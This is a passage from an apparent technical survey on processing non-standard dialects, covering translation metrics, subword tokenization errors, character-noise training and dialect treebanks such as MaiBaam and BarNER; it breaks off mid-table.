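So far the models have mostly read dialect and answered with a label, a short passage or an English sentence. Scoring is harder when they write dialect, because a sentence may have many acceptable spellings. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2023) gives these three Swiss German sentences.

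| Version | Sentence | Meaning | Words that differ from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde | Six staff were treated for injuries | – |
| B | Sächs Mitarbeiter sy wäg Verletzige behandlet worde | The same | 3 of 7 |
| C | Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige beschtraft worde | Six staff were punished because of injuries | 1 of 7 |

Suppose A is the reference. Word error rate is the number of changed, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference. It is 43% for B and 14% for C. Each sentence has six pairs of neighbouring words, and B shares two of them with A while C shares four. BLEU, which counts such matches, would also give a better score to C, in which the injured staff are punished.

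To see how often this happens, Aepli and colleagues had native speakers rate translations from English into the dialects of Bern and Zurich, ten systems for each. They paired up different translations of one sentence that had both received a perfect rating, and then changed the meaning of one of them by hand. If *s* is the score that a metric gives to a version, the metric passes when

|*s*(A) − *s*(B)| < min(*s*(A), *s*(B)) − *s*(C)

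A metric passes an item if it scores the altered translation worst and the gap between the two good translations' scores is smaller than the gap between the worse of those scores and the altered translation's score. BLEU passed on 13.5% of the Bern items and 19.4% of the Zurich items.

Aepli and colleagues compare these rates with a chance level of 50%, which seems too high. A metric that assigned scores at random would rank C last in one case out of three, and the two good translations would be close enough in about half of those cases. Its success rate would be about 17%, so BLEU did roughly as well as random scoring. The best metric, which the researchers built on a language model with additional pretraining on half a million Swiss German sentences, succeeded on 32.0% and 34.7% of items. This is better than chance, but the metric still failed on about two items out of three.

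Metrics are better at ranking whole systems than at scoring single sentences, because many errors cancel out over a long text. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.73 for the Bern systems and 0.59 for the Zurich systems, but only 0.14 and 0.16 for single sentences. This contrast is only approximate, because system and sentence correlations use different formulas. COMET-22, which predicts human ratings with a fine-tuned language model, reached about 0.90 for systems in both dialects.

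*Vuyko Mistral* (2025), a study of translation into dialect, recommends chrF++, which counts shared letter sequences instead of whole words and so tolerates small differences in spelling. The Swiss German results support this recommendation only for scoring whole systems, where chrF++ agreed with the raters better than BLEU did. For single sentences it agreed with them less than BLEU did, and it passed the test with the altered meanings even less often (12.1% and 14.5%). Changing one word leaves most of a sentence's letter sequences in place, even if it reverses the meaning.

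Trained metrics have a different bias, towards the varieties they were trained on. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) found that COMET gives lower scores to translations that are correctly in dialect and higher scores to Modern Standard Arabic. Giving COMET a reference translation only partly reduced this bias. *LQM* (2026), a scheme for classifying translation errors in Arabic dialects, leaves out metrics like COMET because their scores may be less reliable for these varieties. It instead uses a version of BLEU, which has the faults described above.

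As a result, we can learn little about a system from the gap between its BLEU scores for Standard German and Swiss German. Even a perfect writer of Swiss German would score lower, because their spelling would differ from the reference. Tests in which models read dialect and produce labels avoid this problem, but tests in which they produce standard text avoid only part of it. In *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025), three people judged how well a speech recogniser had kept the meaning of 612 recorded dialect sentences. Their ratings correlated at 0.76 with one another, but only at −0.57 with word error rate and 0.48 with BLEU.

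### What robustness should require

Ziems and colleagues call a system dialect invariant if it performs equally well across dialects. This goal is appealing because nobody should get worse service for how they speak, but a model can also reach it by getting worse at the standard dialect. Training RoBERTa on a mixture of synthetic dialects shrank its gap between the standard dialect and Singapore English from 13.0 points to 2.1. The Singapore English score rose by 9.7 points, and the standard score fell by 1.2. The gain outweighed the loss here, but the gap alone would not have shown that.

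A stricter test is whether a model gives the same answer to a question in the dialect and in the standard variety. Faisal and colleagues in effect measure this in their translation tests. Many of the dialects have no English reference translation, so the system translates both the dialect sentence and its standard counterpart, and the second translation serves as the reference for the first. A system that makes the same mistake in both translations is not penalized for it, so the score measures consistency rather than quality. The harmful-flip rate avoids this problem by counting only answers that were right in the standard variety.

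Both demands assume, not always correctly, that a perfect reader would lose nothing. Reviewers of the Vietnamese items found that some had lost part of their meaning when they were rewritten. A person who knows only the standard would also stumble over unfamiliar words. To avoid expecting more of models than of people, Ziems and colleagues include only dialects that speakers of standard American English can understand, and leave out creoles. A more direct method would be to give both versions of a test to readers of the standard and subtract their drop in score from the model's.

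Which readers to compare the model with depends on the purpose. To measure how well a model generalises to a dialect missing from its training, readers who know only the standard variety are the fair comparison, because they haven't learned the dialect either. If the model is meant to serve people who speak the dialect, this comparison is too lenient. They would compare the model with someone from their own region, who might find the dialect version easier than the standard one.

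## How unfamiliar spelling and vocabulary break a model

Someone who reads only Standard German can probably work out that the Alsatian word *Mundàrte* is *Mundarten*, "dialects", because only two letters differ. A language model receives text as subword tokens rather than letters, and one changed letter can replace a familiar token with several short ones that have little to do with the word.

### From a new spelling to a wrong tag

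Alsatian is a group of Alemannic German dialects spoken in eastern France. Blaschke and colleagues show how GBERT, a BERT model pretrained on German, splits the sentence "We speak Alemannic dialects" in Standard German and in Alsatian.

| English | Standard German | Pieces | Alsatian | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We | Wir | Wir | M'r | M + ' + r |
| speak | sprechen | sprechen | redd | red + d |
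| Alemannic | alemannische | al + emann + ische | alemànnischi | al + em + à + nn + isch + i |
| dialects | Mundarten | Mund + arten | Mundàrte | Mund + à + rte |

GBERT's tokenizer, the program that splits text into subwords, breaks the Standard German version into seven pieces and the Alsatian version into 14. *Wir* and *sprechen* are so frequent in German text that each has its own entry in GBERT's subword list. *M'r* and *redd* have no entries, so the tokenizer builds them from shorter ones. *Alemannische* is rare enough to be split in both varieties, but the tokenizer keeps the adjective ending *ische* whole in the Standard German version.

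Each entry in the list has a vector, a long row of numbers that the model learned in pretraining from the contexts in which the piece occurred. The vector for *sprechen* comes from sentences about speaking. A fragment such as *d* or *à* occurred in many unrelated words, so its vector carries little information about any of them. The model handles rare words by combining the vectors of neighbouring pieces, but it had little or no training on these particular combinations. *We're Calling an Intervention* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2024) gives an English example. BERT has a single token for "coffee" but splits the misspelling "cofee" into *co*, *fe* and *e*, and it would have to learn separately that these three pieces together mean the same thing.

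A tagger fine-tuned on standard text learns which vectors usually go with which tags, but dialect text may lack these cues. *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer* (2023) notes that German BERT splits *sonnig* ("sunny") into *sonn* and *ig*, but splits the Swiss German *sunnig* into *sun* and *nig*. Many German adjectives end in *-ig*, and a tagger can't use that cue if the *ig* piece is missing.

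German writers capitalise nouns, and dialect spelling keeps this cue. *Evaluating Pixel Language Models on Non-Standardized Languages* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Blaschke and Plank, 2024) compares a German BERT model that distinguishes capitals with one that ignores them. The two did almost equally well at tagging Standard German (98.6% and 98.5%), but on Swiss German the model that distinguishes capitals scored 54.2% and the other 45.2%.

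When a part-of-speech tagger lacks its usual cues, it guesses in ways that suit the standard language. Aepli and Sennrich (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages*, counted the tags that a tagger trained on Standard German gave to Swiss German words. The tagger overused the tags for names, adjectives and foreign words, and underused those for articles and adverbs. Standard German has only a few articles, and any training set contains all of them, so an unknown word is very unlikely to be an article. In Swiss German, however, even the word for "the" can be unfamiliar. The article *d* occurred in the training data only as a French word, so the tagger had learned to label it as foreign.

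### How closely splitting tracks accuracy

Blaschke and colleagues tested this account on a larger scale. They fine-tuned taggers on eight treebanks of standard languages: Modern Standard Arabic, German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Finnish and the two written standards of Norwegian, Bokmål and Nynorsk. They then tested the taggers on 18 datasets in related varieties, which covered six Finnish, four Arabic and three Norwegian dialect groups, plus Swiss German, Alsatian, Low Saxon, Picard and Occitan. For each language, they compared a model pretrained mainly on that language, such as GBERT, with the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R. They trained each combination of model and treebank five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

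GBERT tagged 98% of words correctly in Standard German, 55% in Swiss German, 44% in Alsatian and 18% in Low Saxon, which is further from Standard German. A model's score on the standard language did not predict its score on dialects. All three kinds of model reached 98% on Standard German, but mBERT scored 14 points higher than GBERT on Alsatian.

To relate these scores to tokenization, Blaschke and colleagues used a simple measure, the split word ratio difference:

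difference = | share of words split in the fine-tuning data − share of words split in the test data |

In the example sentence, GBERT splits two of the four Standard German words and all four Alsatian ones, so the shares of words split differ by 50 percentage points. If splitting causes the errors, accuracy should rise as this difference shrinks.

The researchers varied the difference by adding random spelling errors to the fine-tuning data, which makes the tokenizer split more of its words. They tested six levels of errors with five runs at each, giving 30 results for every model and pair of varieties. The rank correlation between the difference and accuracy was −0.84 for GBERT on Alsatian, −0.82 for GBERT on Swiss German, and −0.91 for the Arabic model AraBERT on Levantine Arabic. A correlation of −1 would mean that a smaller difference always went with higher accuracy. The share of the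 dialect's pieces that also occur in the fine-tuning data was a much less reliable predictor. Its correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.87 to +0.86, possibly because the same piece can occur in words of different classes.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They compare different amounts of spelling errors for the same dialect, so they don't show that dialects with more split words get lower scores. The errors also make the training sentences worse to learn from, regardless of how they affect splitting. When XLM-R was fine-tuned on Nynorsk, its accuracy on West Norwegian fell steadily from 68% to 58% as the errors increased. That decline produced one of the strongest correlations in the study (−0.95), but the tagger may have become less accurate only because its training data got worse.

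The measure failed for XLM-R on Finnish dialects, where the correlations ranged from +0.21 to +0.34 and none was statistically significant. Multilingual models split a smaller share of words in Finnish dialects than in standard Finnish, so adding errors to the standard text widened the gap. XLM-R's accuracy on most of these dialects still rose by three to five points. The measure also failed for mBERT and XLM-R trained on German and tested on Low Saxon (+0.37 and +0.44). In these cases, the errors must have helped in some way other than by matching the amount of splitting.

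### Random typos as a test of the explanation

Aepli and Sennrich had introduced these random errors, called character noise, to improve taggers. They chose 10 to 15% of the words in the fine-tuning data and deleted, replaced or inserted one random character in each, so that "This is a short example" might become "This ius a short example". The tags stayed the same. The errors affect the tokenizer in a similar way to dialect spellings, although they don't imitate any dialect. When noise turned *Wir* into *W(r* in the example sentence above, GBERT split it into three pieces, just as it splits *M'r*.

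Aepli and Sennrich found that adding noise to 15% of the words raised a German BERT model's tagging accuracy on Swiss German from 50.7% to 72.8%. Continuing the model's pretraining on raw Swiss German text had almost the same effect (72.1%), and the two methods together reached 82.1%. Continued pretraining on more Standard German text barely helped (52.1%). For mBERT, which started from 73.1% on Swiss German, noise added only four points.

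Blaschke and colleagues then tried adding noise to up to 95% of the words. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of their taggers, and the column headings give the share of altered words.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | 0% | 15% | 35% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | German | GBERT | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| German | Swiss German | GBERT | 55 | 78 | 80 | 79 |
| German | Alsatian | GBERT | 44 | 71 | 76 | 78 |
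| German | Low Saxon | GBERT | 18 | 35 | 48 | 58 |
| Bokmål | West Norwegian | NorBERT | 33 | 59 | 66 | 61 |
| Bokmål | West Norwegian | XLM-R | 67 | 62 | 61 | 59 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | Egyptian Arabic | AraBERT | 67 | 70 | 66 | 57 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | Maghrebi Arabic | AraBERT | 51 | 54 | 53 | 46 |
| Finnish | Savonian Finnish | XLM-R | 81 | 84 | 85 | 85 |

GBERT's accuracy on Alsatian rose 34 points even though the fine-tuning data contained no Alsatian sentences, and its accuracy on Standard German hardly changed. This is strong evidence that unfamiliar spelling caused much of GBERT's error on Alsatian.

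It is less clear whether noise gets the tagger used to words split into small pieces or makes it rely less on a word's form and more on its neighbours. Aepli and Sennrich found signs of the second. After training with noise, their tagger was more likely to label *d* correctly as an article, although the noise contained no information about that word. They also tried adding a component that explicitly learns which tags tend to follow one another. On its own, this lowered mBERT's accuracy on Swiss German from 70.2% to 69.3%, while noise raised it to 78.6%. Learning the usual order of tags therefore isn't enough if the tagger still depends on exact word forms.

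Another method, BPE-dropout, changes how words are split without changing their spelling. It randomly skips some of the merge steps in byte-pair encoding, so the model sometimes receives a familiar word in smaller pieces. These are mBERT's results, in per cent, for Swiss German and two relatives of Finnish, Karelian and Livvi.

| Trained on | Tested on | No change | Different splits | Changed letters |
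|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Swiss German | 73.1 | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| Finnish | Karelian | 72.4 | 76.4 | 79.2 |
| Finnish | Livvi | 69.3 | 69.7 | 73.0 |

Splitting words differently gave most of the benefit in Swiss German but almost none in Livvi, so a tagger apparently needs training on unfamiliar letters as well as unfamiliar splits. Neither different splits nor noise helped much when the two languages were only distantly related. Noise slightly lowered the score of a tagger trained on German and tested on Karelian, from 57.5% to 55.7%.

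### What noise cannot repair

The West Norwegian results show that the same dialect can be a spelling problem for one model and not for another. Noise doubled the accuracy of NorBERT, a Norwegian model, but lowered XLM-R's by five points. NorBERT's 66% with noise was close to XLM-R's 67% without it, so noise seems to have fixed a weakness that XLM-R didn't have. The best West Norwegian result under any training was 69%, about 30 points below the scores on written Norwegian. The dialect sentences are transcripts of recorded speech, so word choice, sentence structure and the differences between speech and writing may all contribute to the rest of the gap.

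In the Arabic dialects, noise raised AraBERT's accuracy by one to three points, but large amounts lowered it. Noise had little splitting to correct, because AraBERT separates stems from prefixes and suffixes before it looks up subwords and doesn't split dialect words more often than Modern Standard Arabic words. Its accuracy was still only 51 to 67% on the dialects, against 94% on the standard. XLM-R has a similar gap in Finnish, where it splits fewer words in the dialects than in the standard but scores 17 to 22 points lower on them without noise.

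Different words and grammar probably explain much of these gaps, but the test data may also contribute. The Arabic dialect sentences are tweets, with hashtags and emoticons. The Arabic and Finnish dialect data also had their own tag sets, and a linguist who specialises in neither language converted them to the Universal Dependencies scheme. Some apparent errors may be mismatches between the original tag sets and Universal Dependencies.

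The effect of unfamiliar word forms is clearer in sentence-level tasks. In *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise*, Srivastava and Chiang trained models to recognise the purpose of short commands and questions, such as setting an alarm or asking about the weather. When they added copies of the training sentences with character-level noise in every word, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 95.3% on Swiss German and from 59.5% to about 90% on South Tyrolean. One recognisable word is often enough for this task, and noise helps a model connect *sunnig* with the standard German *sonnig* ("sunny").

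Swiss German speakers use *Wecker* ("alarm clock") where the German training sentences mostly have *Alarm*, and random letter changes won't turn one word into the other. *Wecker* is also a Standard German word with its own token, so splitting isn't the problem. The model had too few training examples that linked the word to setting an alarm.

Noise also failed to help with two harder tasks in the same study. Models trained with noise were slightly worse at sorting Moldovan news by topic, and they did not consistently improve at judging the sentiment of tweets in Latin American Spanish. Aepli and Sennrich had found a gain of 1.4 points with mBERT on the same Moldovan news, so the effect on this task is small in either direction. Srivastava and Chiang suggest that noise works best if the task depends on a few surface cues and the unfamiliar pieces are short. They couldn't test these two conditions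 separately because they didn't have every task in every dialect.

### Nine controlled changes to English

Real dialects differ from the standard in spelling, endings and vocabulary at once. To study these differences one at a time, Srivastava and Chiang made nine artificial varieties of English in a 2024 study. They altered sentences from Wikipedia, hid one word in each and had BERT and mBERT fill it in. They fine-tuned the models on 264, 2,641 or 26,415 sentences with the same alteration, then tested them on 931 new ones, always hiding a word that all nine alterations affect. The score is the percentage of hidden subword tokens the model guessed correctly. The first four columns of scores are for BERT, by number of training sentences.

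| Change | Example | 0 | 264 | 2,641 | 26,415 | mBERT, 26,415 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | boots | 58.8 | 52.4 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 34.4 |
| Swap voiced and voiceless consonants | boots → poodz | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 | 13.2 |
| Move every letter one place along the alphabet | boots → cpput | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 | 5.2 |
| Split words at random | boot + s | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 11.6 | 11.1 |
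| Split words into letters | b + o + o + t + s | 5.4 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 26.5 | 29.7 |
| Turn words into Pig Latin | boots → ootsbay | 9.3 | 15.3 | 14.8 | 23.1 | 21.3 |
| Drop grammatical endings | boots → boot | 1.5 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 37.6 | 30.0 |
| Exchange prefixes and suffixes | nonsense → absense | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 35.7 | 41.7 |
| Use a more specific word | boot → buskin | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 | 28.9 |
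| Use the opposite word | hot → cold | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 | 33.6 |

More training text helped BERT much less with altered spelling than with new words and meanings. When the training set grew from 2,641 to 26,415 sentences, BERT gained 3.5 points on the swapped consonants and 0.8 on the shifted alphabet, compared with 21.2 on the exchanged prefixes and suffixes, 20.1 on the more specific words and 10.5 on the opposites.

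Srivastava and Chiang attribute this to the model's lack of direct access to letters. To learn that "cold" now appears where "hot" used to, the model has to connect one known token with another. The rule "write *p* for *b*" is even simpler for a person, but it produces different tokens in almost every word. Because those tokens don't directly show the letter pattern, the model has to learn the new spellings more or less word by word.

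The contrast is large, but three features of the experiment probably exaggerate it. The models had to produce the altered words, which is harder than recognising them. A tagger could label "poodz" a noun without being able to spell it. Fine-tuning adjusted only the part of the model that combines token vectors, so the vectors for word fragments couldn't improve. In the variety with randomly split words, the right answer is partly random, so no amount of data could lead to a high score.

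Scores for different changes are also hard to compare, because the hidden words break into different pieces, and some pieces are easier to guess. This may be why mBERT did better on words with exchanged prefixes and suffixes (41.7) than on unaltered English (34.4). Each figure comes from a single training run, and BERT's score for dropped endings fell 3.4 points with more data before rising again. A gain of 3.5 points for swapped consonants could therefore be partly due to chance.

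Srivastava and Chiang used BERT because they could be confident that its pretraining data didn't include these varieties. They describe some of the changes as stress tests. Real spelling differences are milder than moving every letter one place along the alphabet, and they leave many words intact, as the large gains from noise in Swiss German suggest. For models of this type, the experiment suggests that noise can make up for small differences in spelling, but that new words require more than a few hundred sentences of text in the dialect.

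### Reading pixels, letters or bytes

If the subword list causes the damage, a model without one should do better on dialects. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues tested this with a model that reads each sentence as an image cut into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden squares. An unusual letter changes only a small part of the image. They pretrained this pixel model on the same German text as an existing German BERT and fine-tuned both on the same Standard German data. The results below are in per cent and use the BERT version that distinguishes capitals.

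| Task | Test variety | BERT | Pixel model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Standard German | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Tagging | Swiss German | 54.2 | 62.1 |
| Tagging | Alsatian | 34.1 | 48.2 |
| Tagging | Bavarian | 43.1 | 48.4 |
| Recognising the purpose of a request | Standard German | 98.2 | 97.0 |
| Recognising the purpose of a request | Swiss German | 62.4 | 83.8 |

The pixel model was better on every dialect here, which supports the idea that subwords cause part of the drop in accuracy. But its advantage depends on the training data. When the researchers trained the taggers on a different German treebank, BERT's accuracy on Swiss German rose to 63.1%, and the pixel model was only 0.3 points ahead. BERT was better at tagging names and, in most cases, at sorting text by topic. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that memory helps BERT with names, which may also vary less between varieties than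 other words do.

Adding character noise takes fewer resources than building a new kind of model and seems to work better. Blaschke and colleagues trained GBERT with noise on the same German treebank as the pixel model and tested it on the same Swiss German corpus. It reached 80%, compared with 62.1% for the pixel model. The pixel model's remaining errors can't come from subwords, and many probably come from grammar and vocabulary that it never learned.

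Other models read individual bytes, the units in which computers store letters. Recent tests of these models cover spelling exercises but not dialects. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) compared a byte model with a similar subword model. The byte model spelled out 97.3% of words correctly and the subword model 91.5%, so models can learn a good deal about spelling without seeing letters. The subword model was better at replacing whole words, scoring 37.5% to the byte model's 21.2%.

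*One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a much larger existing model, with 27 billion weights, to read bytes. The model's score on exercises with Chinese characters rose from 54.4% to 64.0%. When the models could reason at length before answering, the gain was smaller, from 87.8% to 89.1%. The converted model also lost some of its knowledge about the characters, such as how to pronounce them, and its output took two to four times as many units. Reading bytes may well help with dialect spelling, but these results suggest that the gain would come with drawbacks and might be small in models that can reason.

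Splitting words can even help a model recognise a dialect. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, pretrained a separate BERT model for each of several tokenizers. The best tokenizer for tasks in which spelling should make no difference was not the best for tasks such as identifying a dialect or an author. Splitting "doin" into *do* and *in* may make the meaning harder to find, but the ending *in* is a good clue to how the writer speaks.

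*Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast. It measures how many tokens a tokenizer needs for a sentence compared with its English translation. mBERT and the small language model Phi-3.5 tended to score lower on varieties that needed more tokens when they had to copy an answer out of a passage, but higher when they had to identify the dialect. The comparison spans many languages and scripts, so the amount of training text for each language could explain part of both trends.

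### Do large language models still have this problem?

Today's large language models also use subwords, and they still split dialect text more than standard text, though often only slightly. According to *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, the tokenizer of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, produces 1.78 tokens per word for Standard German and 1.88 for the German dialects tested. The increase is larger in Italian, from 1.82 to 2.14. In Arabic the number barely rises, from 5.43 to 5.46, because Llama 2 has so few Arabic subwords that it already breaks standard text almost into single letters.

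The same study repeated the noise experiment on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. The researchers continued its pretraining on web text in the standard languages, which was left unchanged, split differently, or altered by changing letters. They then trained small classifiers on standard text and tested them on dialects. Here are six of the nine tests, scored by accuracy for purpose and topic, and by F1 for names.

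| Dialects and task | No extra pretraining | Plain text | Different splits | Changed letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, purpose of a request | 61.1 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 71.2 |
| German, names | 42.7 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 45.7 |
| Italian, purpose of a request | 70.4 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| Italian, names | 51.6 | 54.5 | 53.8 | 55.6 |
| Arabic, topic | 73.9 | 76.8 | 76.1 | 77.6 |
| Arabic, names | 50.3 | 54.0 | 52.9 | 52.7 |

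Any additional pretraining in a language may help, so the fair baseline is additional pretraining on plain text. Compared with that baseline, changing letters in the training text added between 2.6 and 5.8 points in the three German tests, but less than one point in Arabic, where it made name recognition worse. As with the BERT-era taggers, noise helped most where dialects differ mainly in spelling. Splitting words differently without changing their letters did worse than plain text in seven of the nine tests. For Llama 2, unfamiliar letters therefore seem to matter more than the number of pieces.

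*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested the tokenizer's role more directly in English. Yang gave nine newer models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families the same reasoning problems in standard American English and African American English, then forced the models to read both versions one character at a time. If subwords caused the accuracy gap between the dialects, the gap should have shrunk. It narrowed in four models and widened in five, with no significant change overall.

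This rules out the splitting of the input when a model answers as the main cause, at least in this dialect. Subwords could still contribute, because the models learned from text split into subwords. African American English is also a mild case. It needed only 0.07 more tokens per word on average than standard English, and many of its differences are in grammar. A rule-generated version of Singapore English needed fewer tokens than standard English, but BERT still lost 15.7 points on such text when answering questions.

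Yang also compared African American English with random damage to the standard text, such as swapping letters or deleting about 15% of them. This damage, or translating the problem into another language, lowered the models' scores by 0.04 to 1.23 points on average, while the dialect lowered them by 3.09. A BERT-type model loses much of its accuracy when the spelling is unfamiliar, but these newer models lose little on misspelled English and more on the dialect.

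The models' trouble may have more to do with how little of the dialect was in their pretraining data. Before instruction tuning, all nine models predicted African American English less well than standard English. The difference was equivalent to giving each actual next token, on average, only about 57% of the probability it had in standard English. Yang didn't train any models, so she couldn't test whether more dialect text would remove the difference. Her tokenizer experiments cover open models of up to 12 billion weights. She also found an accuracy gap in GPT-5.5, a much stronger 2026 model from OpenAI, but she couldn't run those experiments on it because its internal workings aren't public.

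Dialects with less written text than African American English remain difficult even at the level of single words. *Make Every Letter Count* (2025) tested whether six open models could tell if a Bavarian word was a translation of a given German word, an inflected form of a translation, or neither. The best, a Mistral model with 123 billion weights, had an F1 of 0.55 for true translations. It found 72% of them, but fewer than half of the pairs it accepted were right. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, found 86%, but only 27% of the pairs it accepted were right. These models are well behind the best of 2026. The web text they were trained on probably contained many examples of common English misspellings, but far fewer of the various spellings of a Bavarian word.

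## Labelled dialect data for tagging and named-entity recognition

To measure how well a tagger handles a dialect, researchers need hand-tagged sentences in that dialect, and very few exist. Release 2.18 of the Universal Dependencies treebanks (2026) contains 37.4 million tokens (words and punctuation marks), but only about 15,000 of them, or one in 2,500, are Bavarian.

### The Bavarian treebank MaiBaam

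All of the Bavarian text is in MaiBaam, which Blaschke and colleagues released in 2024. They labelled the dialect of each of its 1,070 sentences as precisely as the source allowed.

| Dialect group | Tokens | Sentences | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bavarian | 833 | 65 | 5.5% |
| Between North and Central | 793 | 47 | 5.3% |
| Central Bavarian | 3,303 | 221 | 22.0% |
| Between Central and South | 1,130 | 50 | 7.5% |
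| South Bavarian | 995 | 70 | 6.6% |
| Unclear | 7,969 | 617 | 53.0% |
| Total | 15,023 | 1,070 | 100% |

The dialect group is unclear for over half of the tokens because some sources give no place and others name only a region with several dialects, such as Austria. Some of the known places have very little data. Carinthia has four sentences, and Upper Austria has five sentences totalling 43 tokens.

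The genres are uneven too. Wikipedia articles make up 53% of the tokens, example sentences about grammar 17%, commands to a digital assistant 13%, Wikipedia discussion pages 11% and fairy tales 6%. The fairy tales also come from the Bavarian Wikipedia, which therefore supplied at least 70% of the treebank.

One computational linguistics student, who speaks a related dialect but not Bavarian, annotated MaiBaam. Three Bavarian speakers helped with unclear words and constructions. Because only one person annotated the treebank, it has no agreement rate, the usual check on whether two people following the same guidelines choose the same tags. MaiBaam's documentation leaves the entry for quality measures empty. We therefore don't know how many of a system's apparent errors are mistakes in the treebank or tags that another annotator would have accepted.

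Blaschke and colleagues tested several systems on the whole treebank in 2024. They used versions trained on GSD, a German treebank of 292,000 words from news, reviews, Wikipedia and other websites. UDPipe and Stanza are ready-made tools for tagging and parsing. The other rows show models the team fine-tuned, with or without character noise. Scores are in per cent.

| System | Words tagged correctly | Words with the right link and relation |
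|---|---|---|
| UDPipe | 80.3 | 65.8 |
| mBERT with noise | 78.7 | 55.0 |
| mBERT | 77.5 | 52.5 |
| GBERT with noise | 74.7 | 50.6 |
| XLM-R with noise | 72.5 | 48.8 |
| GBERT | 58.9 | 36.4 |
| XLM-R | 55.0 | 31.4 |
| Stanza | 42.3 | 24.9 |

These systems perform similarly on Standard German, but on Bavarian the best tagger scores 38 points higher than the worst. Blaschke and colleagues report that Stanza's Standard German scores are very high and similar to UDPipe's, and in the 2023 tokenization study GBERT, mBERT and XLM-R all tagged 98% of Standard German words correctly. Stanza has one fixed vector for each whole German word, which helps little when the spelling differs. UDPipe also builds vectors from characters, which Blaschke and colleagues think helps it with Bavarian spelling.

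mBERT was 22 points ahead of XLM-R before noise, probably because its pretraining text included the Bavarian Wikipedia, and with it some of the test sentences. More German training data did not help. UDPipe's version trained on HDT, a treebank of web news about 12 times the size of GSD, tagged only 76.4% of the words correctly. GSD covers more kinds of text, which may matter more than its size.

Even the best result is somewhat generous. It depends heavily on common tags, and UDPipe's F1 is only 62.5% if every tag counts equally. Blaschke and colleagues also gave the systems the correct word boundaries. When UDPipe had to find the words itself, its F1 for that step alone was 96.8%, and a tag can't be right if the word boundaries are wrong. UDPipe may also have had a small advantage. To save time, the team pre-filled some tags where two UDPipe models agreed, using only tags that had proved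 over 95% reliable. The annotator could correct them, but any error the annotator missed would count as a right answer for UDPipe.

### Treebanks for other dialects

Many dialects have even less labelled data. This table draws on the current Universal Dependencies catalogue, and a dash means the catalogue gives no figure.

| Variety | Texts | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss German | Several dialects and genres | 100 |
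| Alsatian | Several genres | – |
| Low Saxon | Eight dialect groups; stories, novels, speeches and letters, mostly from the 19th and early 20th centuries | – |
| South Levantine Arabic | Sentences from MADAR, a project on Arabic dialects | 100 |
| Algerian Arabic | Online text in Latin script, often mixed with other languages | – |
| Griko, a Greek variety of southern Italy | Written sources from the late 19th to the late 20th century | 100 |
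| Norwegian dialects | No treebank, only the two written standards | 0 |
| Finnish dialects | No treebank | 0 |
| African American English | No treebank | 0 |

The catalogue has 14 English treebanks. One contains software requirements and two contain sentences by learners, but none is devoted to African American English. Tagged text for some of the missing dialects exists elsewhere, including the Norwegian and Finnish data in the 2023 tokenization study.

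The Universal Dependencies collection has grown quickly, from 283 treebanks in May 2024, when MaiBaam joined, to 339 in November 2025, according to its *Download UD treebanks*. The catalogue now lists treebanks for four dialects of Hausa and for the Greek of Lesbos, Crete and Cyprus. But a new treebank may represent very few people. The Cretan one consists of folk tales that a single storyteller told on the radio. Its training and test sentences both come from him, so a tagger that scores well has learned his speech, but perhaps not much about Cretan in general.

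### Names in Bavarian

*Basti* and *Wastl* are both short forms of Sebastian, but a model that has learned names only from Standard German text may recognise *Basti* and miss *Wastl*. *Sebastian, Basti, Wastl?!* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents BarNER, the first hand-annotated dataset of names in a German dialect. It contains about 161,000 tokens, 76,000 from the Bavarian Wikipedia and 86,000 from tweets.

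Short forms of names are more common in Bavarian than in Standard German. The surname usually comes first, as in *Dreßen Thomas*, and first names take an article, as in *d'Maria*. Munich is *Minga* and Germany is *Deitschland*. In long names of organisations, Bavarian uses *vo* ("of") where Standard German uses the genitive case.

Ordinary words cause errors as well. German capitalises all nouns, so a capital letter doesn't identify a name, and some models labelled *Haisl* ("house") and *Bazi* ("rascal") as names because the spellings were unfamiliar. Much of the vocabulary is unfamiliar in this way. Peng and colleagues compared the 1,000 most frequent words in each of their corpora, and their figures imply that the Bavarian and German Wikipedia texts share only about 230, compared with about 590 for German Wikipedia and German news.

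Two people independently annotated BarNER's test portions, so it has agreement rates, which MaiBaam lacks. Scoring the names one annotator marked against those the other marked gives an F1 of 90.5 for Wikipedia and 87.6 for tweets. These figures roughly indicate how well a system could score before its remaining errors become matters of opinion.

The main experiments used XLM-R, whose pretraining text included German but no Bavarian. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned it on five corpora, separately and together, and averaged the scores from three runs. The columns show F1 scores on three of the test sets.

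| Fine-tuned on | Bavarian Wikipedia | Bavarian tweets | German Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
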